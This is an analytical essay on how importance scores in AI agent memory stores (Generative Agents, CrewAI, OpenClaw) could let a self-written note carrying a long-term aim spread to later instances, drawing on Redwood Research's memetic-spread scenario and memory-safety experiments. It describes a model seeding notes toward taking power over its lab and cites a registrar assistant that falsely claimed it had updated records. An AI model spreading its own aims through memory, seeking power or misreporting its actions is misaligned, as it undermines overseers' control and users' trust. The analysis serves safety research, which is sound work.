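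The leniency figures don't apply to importance scores. Wrong answers can be identified, but nobody has an answer key for which notes are unimportant, so there is no equivalent rate to compare. A model that misses its own mistakes also doesn't necessarily overrate its own goals. In the test by Luo and colleagues, GPT-4o made the opposite error, underrating much of the evidence that later questions needed.

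An entry's importance is also separate from its accuracy. The checkout note might claim that half the tax calculation has moved when only a third has, and still deserve a high importance rating because the next session will work on that calculation. If the system stores only the importance score, nothing warns the reader to check the claim. A self-grade could provide that warning, but the experiments show that it often fails.

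These studies also measured facts, queries and choices of tools, and none of them gave the agent an aim of its own that could influence how it scored its records. A stated aim, such as "Finish the rest, then measure", isn't true or false, so leniency doesn't apply to it. The nearest case is a control in *Lessons from Luck*, where the memory was an instruction to use the worse tool first, with no reason given. This instruction raised the share of choices that went to the worse tool by 13.7 percentage points on average, but almost all of the effect came from four models. The effect was 55 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and less than half a point for seven other models. Yet two of those seven, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7, chose the worse tool more than 10% of the time after reading their own lessons about a chance failure. A model that ignores an unexplained instruction in its memory may therefore still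 follow advice that comes with an explanation.

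## A note about an aim, followed through a scored memory store

In Nakayashiki's control, a researcher wrote the instruction that the models found in memory. An agent could also write such an instruction itself if it had an aim that it wanted later instances to share. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a post that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published by August 2025, describes how this might happen.

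In the post's scenario, a model at an AI lab sometimes dislikes part of how the lab treats AI systems. Usually it does little about this, though it might replace the meaningless filler in a model's input with something more pleasant. But occasionally an instance writes a salient note to make later instances more inclined to improve the treatment of AI systems. Through such notes, the concern could grow into a long-term aim strong enough for the model to try to take power over the lab. The post adds that the model's motives may be justifiable.

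Redwood Research calls this memetic spread, by analogy with ideas that pass from one person to another. Long-term memory makes a rare disposition more common or stronger.

An instance with a long-term aim gains by changing what later instances want, because they can carry on the work, while an instance that only wants to finish today's task gains nothing from this. If a model picks up various aims, the long-term ones are therefore more likely to reach later instances, and many long-term aims that involve gaining influence are dangerous.

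The post doesn't discuss importance scores, but its argument applies to them. If an agent rates its own entries, its reason for writing the note also gives it a reason to score the note highly. A model could also overrate the note unintentionally, just because the note concerns a goal, though there is almost no direct evidence that models do this.

The author describes the risk as speculative and writes that "we haven't seen clear concrete examples of it". It was also unclear what kind of memory would carry the values. Redwood Research's 2026 follow-up, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky" and describes spread during deployment as the most plausible way for current models to become consistently misaligned. It says this is still quite unlikely for now, partly because the models are unreliable and plan poorly over long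 periods. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) has since reported simulations in which later agents sometimes acted on aims that an earlier agent had left in memory. The agents loaded that memory in every session, so importance ratings played no part.

To see what a rating would add, suppose the online shop's agent leaves the note "AI systems here deserve better treatment. Help bring it about", rated 9 out of 10. The same store holds the note about the invoice tests that fail at midnight, rated 3. On Thursday, a later instance needs the invoice note. The post's scenario involves a memory that people can't read, whereas the three designs below store ordinary text that a developer or owner can open.

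### An append-only store ranked by a formula

Generative Agents never deletes an entry, so the welfare note would stay in the store whether it was rated 2 or 9. The rating matters when the agent searches, because the system adds it to the recency and relevance scores with equal weight.

Suppose Thursday comes 30 days after the agent wrote both notes. The ratings in the store run from 1 to 10, and some entries have gone so long without retrieval that their recency is close to zero. The invoice note matches the search best, with a relevance of 1, and the welfare note matches it worst, with a relevance of 0. The table shows the invoice note's score and three possible scores for the welfare note.

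| Entry | Last retrieved | Rating | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice note | 30 days ago | 3 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Welfare note | 30 days ago | 9 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Welfare note | Yesterday | 3 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| Welfare note | Yesterday | 9 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 1.78 |

The welfare note is unrelated to the search, but its rating of 9 and its retrieval yesterday together rank it above the only note that answers the question. Neither would be enough alone to rank it first.

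The rating also makes it more likely that the note was retrieved yesterday. On the day the agent writes it, the welfare note scores 1.89 even for a search on an unrelated subject. An equally recent note with a rating of 3 needs a relevance above 0.67 to outrank it. A prompt usually has room for several entries, so the welfare note would probably be retrieved often in its first days, and each retrieval makes it count as recent again.

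The 9 also contributes 6% of the points required to trigger the next reflection. During that reflection, the model might conclude that the agent cares about how AI systems are treated, and the system would store that conclusion as a new entry with its own rating. The aim would then have two entries in the store, the second due almost entirely to the model's summary rather than to the 9.

Retrieving the note puts it into the prompt but doesn't make the model adopt the aim. The unexplained instruction in Nakayashiki's control had almost no effect on seven of the eleven models, and it concerned only a choice between two tools for a task the model already had. A model may be even less likely to adopt an aim that its user never mentioned.

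### A store where a model also merges and deletes

In CrewAI, the rating matters less from the start. By default, an entry's composite score is 0.5 × similarity + 0.3 × recency + 0.2 × importance, and recency halves every 30 days. A rating of 9 out of 10 becomes an importance of 0.9, which adds 0.12 more to the score than the invoice note's 0.3.

If the index uses cosine distance, the welfare note has a similarity of about 0.5 to Thursday's search even though it is unrelated. If the invoice note has 0.75, the scores on the day the agent writes both notes are:

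welfare note = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.73

invoice note = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.735

The invoice note narrowly ranks first and stays ahead as both notes age. The documented formula uses an entry's age, so a search doesn't make the welfare note recent again, whereas in Generative Agents it would. After about 22 days, the welfare note ranks below a brand-new note that is equally unrelated to the search and has an importance of only 0.3.

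The 9 also depends on a model call that can fail. If the call fails, CrewAI stores the welfare note with an importance of 0.5, which lowers its score by 0.08.

Merging and deletion work differently from ranking. When the system saves a new entry, it compares it with at most five existing records, and a model reviews those with a similarity above 0.85. The documentation doesn't mention importance as a reason to keep or delete a record. The welfare note's score of 9 therefore gives it no documented protection from being merged or deleted, though the model might still consider the score if the prompt includes it.

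Suppose several later instances write their own notes about how AI systems are treated. If the notes are similar enough, the model can merge them into one record, which limits how much space the subject takes up. But the model also writes the merged text, and it could turn several vague remarks into one firm instruction. If no instance writes anything similar, the model never reviews the welfare note. The note stays in the store, and its ranking falls, but any search that matches it closely can still find it.

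The developer's settings determine which instances can find the note. By default, all agents in a crew share one memory, so a note from one agent can reach the rest. A developer can instead limit an agent to one branch of the store or let it read a shared branch without writing to it. A note stays in its branch even if it is rated 9. Redwood Research suggests using several independent memory banks and deleting memories periodically to limit spread, and CrewAI's branches make both fairly easy.

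### A store with fixed promotion gates

OpenClaw's agent would write the welfare note in its daily file, so the note would have to be promoted to `MEMORY.md` to reach every later instance. The rating wouldn't help, because the promotion gates ignore it. If the agent works mostly on checkout pages and invoices, its searches will rarely return a note about the treatment of AI systems, and the low recall count alone will keep the note from being promoted.

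If the note does pass, the code adds up to three trigger phrases and an importance value from 1 to 10, all derived from the candidate. OpenClaw doesn't document how it calculates the importance value, so the note's original 9 might change. This hardly matters, because later instances read the file in every session whatever the note's value, which affects only searches.

A promoted entry never has to pass the gates again. Consolidation leaves it unchanged unless the model merges or replaces it. When the file gets too long, the code can also remove whole sections added by earlier promotions. Otherwise the note stays until someone edits the file, even if no instance searches for it again. Each promoted entry keeps a reference to the lines in the daily file it came from, so an owner who finds the welfare note can trace it back.

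Redwood Research suggests watching how often instances refer to a memory, since an unusual pattern could be a sign of spread. OpenClaw already collects much of this information, but it treats a high count as a reason to promote an entry. The count that might alert an owner to the welfare note would therefore also help promote the note to `MEMORY.md`.

The gates favour current work, as the shop's owner would want for the checkout note. According to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, agents often choose steps that make sense individually but lead away from the overall goal. A store that keeps the goal explicit reduces this drift. A rule against storing aims would keep out the welfare note, but it would also keep out "Finish the rest, then measure".

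The user asked for only one of the two notes, and an importance score doesn't record which. OpenClaw's origin labels come closer because they distinguish text the owner typed from text the agent derived, but both kinds can become candidates. CrewAI lets a developer attach a source to each entry, which could also record whose idea it was. Neither label would be enough, because an agent often has to work out useful sub-goals that its user never stated.

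### What repeated selection would do

A rating that favours notes about aims could also change the mix of notes in the whole store. The size of the change depends on how many times the store selects notes.

Suppose 5% of notes are goal-related and the system keeps them 1.5 times as often as others. Nobody has measured either figure for a real agent. After n rounds of selection, the share of goal-related notes is:

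share = 0.05 × 1.5ⁿ / (0.05 × 1.5ⁿ + 0.95)

One round gives 0.075 / 1.025, or 7.3%. Five rounds give 28.6%.

If a store holds 1,000 notes, 50 of them goal-related, the first round might keep 60% of the goal-related notes and 40% of the rest. That leaves 30 goal-related notes and 380 others, so 7.3% of the store is goal-related. A second round with the same scores and cutoff removes nothing, because every remaining note has already passed. To reach 28.6%, something has to judge the notes again in each round and favour the goal-related ones every time.

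Those five rounds would also nearly empty the store, leaving about 4 goal-related notes and 10 others. But a working agent keeps adding notes, so the last column of the table shows the result if the agent refills the store to 1,000 after each round and 5% of the new notes are goal-related.

| Rounds | Same scores, same cutoff | New scores each round, no new notes | New scores each round, store refilled |
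|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 10.6% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 15.1% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 21.0% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 28.6% | 7.2% |

The share in the refilled store levels off at 7.3%, where the new notes lower it as much as selection raises it. The level depends on how many notes the system deletes. If it keeps 90% of the goal-related notes and 60% of the others, the ratio is still 1.5, but the share levels off at 17%. In Redwood Research's scenario, instances that read a note about an aim also write more such notes, so the 5% share among new notes rises too. Selection by importance score doesn't cause that rise.

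Few designs come close to the middle column. None of the three above repeatedly re-scores its whole store. NOOA does re-score importance during consolidation, but a model that reads the same text twice will probably give it a similar score, so the second round would remove much less than the first. A store that deletes its lowest-scored entries whenever it is full can select more than once using old scores, because the cutoff rises as higher-scored notes arrive.

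These figures are also relevant to a dispute about the scenario itself. Sceptics argue that selection among text memories is weaker and more benign than training, because training changes the model's weights over many rounds, whereas a memory store only selects texts for the same unchanged model to read. Selection is especially slow for long-term aims, since a system that keeps entries according to how well they serve a six-month project completes only two rounds a year. Entries that help with today's task can go through a round every night, and would crowd out those that take longer to prove useful. On this view, the first things to spread through memory would be the faults that developers already see in training, such as sloppy work and shortcuts.

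People who take the scenario more seriously reply that a deployed agent has more reason than a model in training to think about later instances, because it returns to the same project and its notes affect how the project goes, while almost nothing a model does in a training exercise lasts beyond it. They also expect future systems to keep learning while they work, which would bring back much of the selection pressure of training. The sceptics seem to have the better case about stores like these three, which hold plain text and go through few rounds of selection, but a weaker one about memory that people can't read or models whose developers train them continuously on their own work.

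### Eight memory designs over long use

Testers can give a model an artificial memory before its release, but Redwood Research points out that they may not be able to reproduce the long chain of events behind a real one. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, May 2026) describes the closest experiment so far, which follows agents as they accumulate ordinary memories. The agents were office assistants that answered emails for a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registrar and employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The experiment compared eight memory designs, including that of Generative Agents, with an assistant that had no memory.

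Counting mistakes over time would have been misleading, because in the Enron mailbox unsafe answers also accumulated for the assistant without memory, while the emails were becoming more sensitive. So the researchers replayed the mailbox, and after every 200 messages they froze the memory and had the assistant answer the same 40 test messages without storing anything. They attributed a violation to memory if the answer was unsafe, the assistant without memory answered safely, and the unsafe part matched something the search had returned.

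The share of violations usually rose as the memory grew. In the two simulated offices, it reached about 30% to 50% for four designs: Generative Agents, a plain similarity search over everything stored, and two designs that also summarise. It stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a design that keeps only the latest messages. Rates were lower on the Enron mailboxes, at roughly 5% to 15%. The highest figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers built a stress test from messages that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. They report the same upward trend at lower rates on randomly chosen messages.

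The plain similarity search has no importance score, and its violations rose too, so a rating isn't needed for the effect. Whether a rating makes the effect better or worse is unknown, because the study has no version of Generative Agents without the importance term. Al-Tawaha and colleagues connect the steep increases to searches that reach far back in time and to summaries that mix details from different people, and they give Generative Agents as an example of both. But in their appendix, they rate it at only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of what its searches return is summarised, compared with 0.8 for one of the others. Summaries therefore seem an unlikely explanation for its results.

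Errors by the automated judge also raised the figures. A person checked 855 pairs of answers, in 161 of which the judge had attributed a violation to memory. The person agreed in only 81 of those cases, but found none that the judge had missed. In the registrar tests, the person agreed with only 29% of such verdicts. The researchers argue that these errors are equally common at every memory size, so they raise the curve without changing its slope. This is less certain when the judge mistakes a person's own record for a leak of someone else's. That error requires the record to be in memory, so it could become more common as memory grows.

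Most of these violations were leaks or outdated facts and involved no aim. The closest any came to carrying an aim forward was reusing an old decision. A student asked the registrar's assistant to confirm that a waiver was now approved, and the assistant found an old approval in memory. It told the student that the waiver was fully approved and that it had updated the records, as if the old approval gave it the authority to do so.

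The researchers also shuffled the order of the messages, and the upward trend remained for most designs. This suggests that the amount of stored content matters more than its order. Redwood Research's scenario depends on order because each note strengthens the concern that produces the next, and the experiment doesn't test that process.

A second experiment comes closer to testing whether a reader follows a stored note. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave agents on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, 20 routine developer tasks. In each task, the memory contained one of the agent's own workflow notes, which would expose a password or other credential if the agent followed it. The researchers kept this note the same while adding up to 20,000 tokens of harmless developer notes around it.

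The agents exposed credentials more often as the memory grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and steepest for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw. None of the agents pointed out the problem. The researchers suggest that a longer memory draws attention away from safety instructions and makes working with credentials look routine, but they didn't test the two explanations separately.

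A stored note can therefore have more effect on later instances without a higher rating or more copies. But the users in this experiment had asked for the work that the notes described. An agent that finds the welfare note while repairing an invoice build has received no such request.
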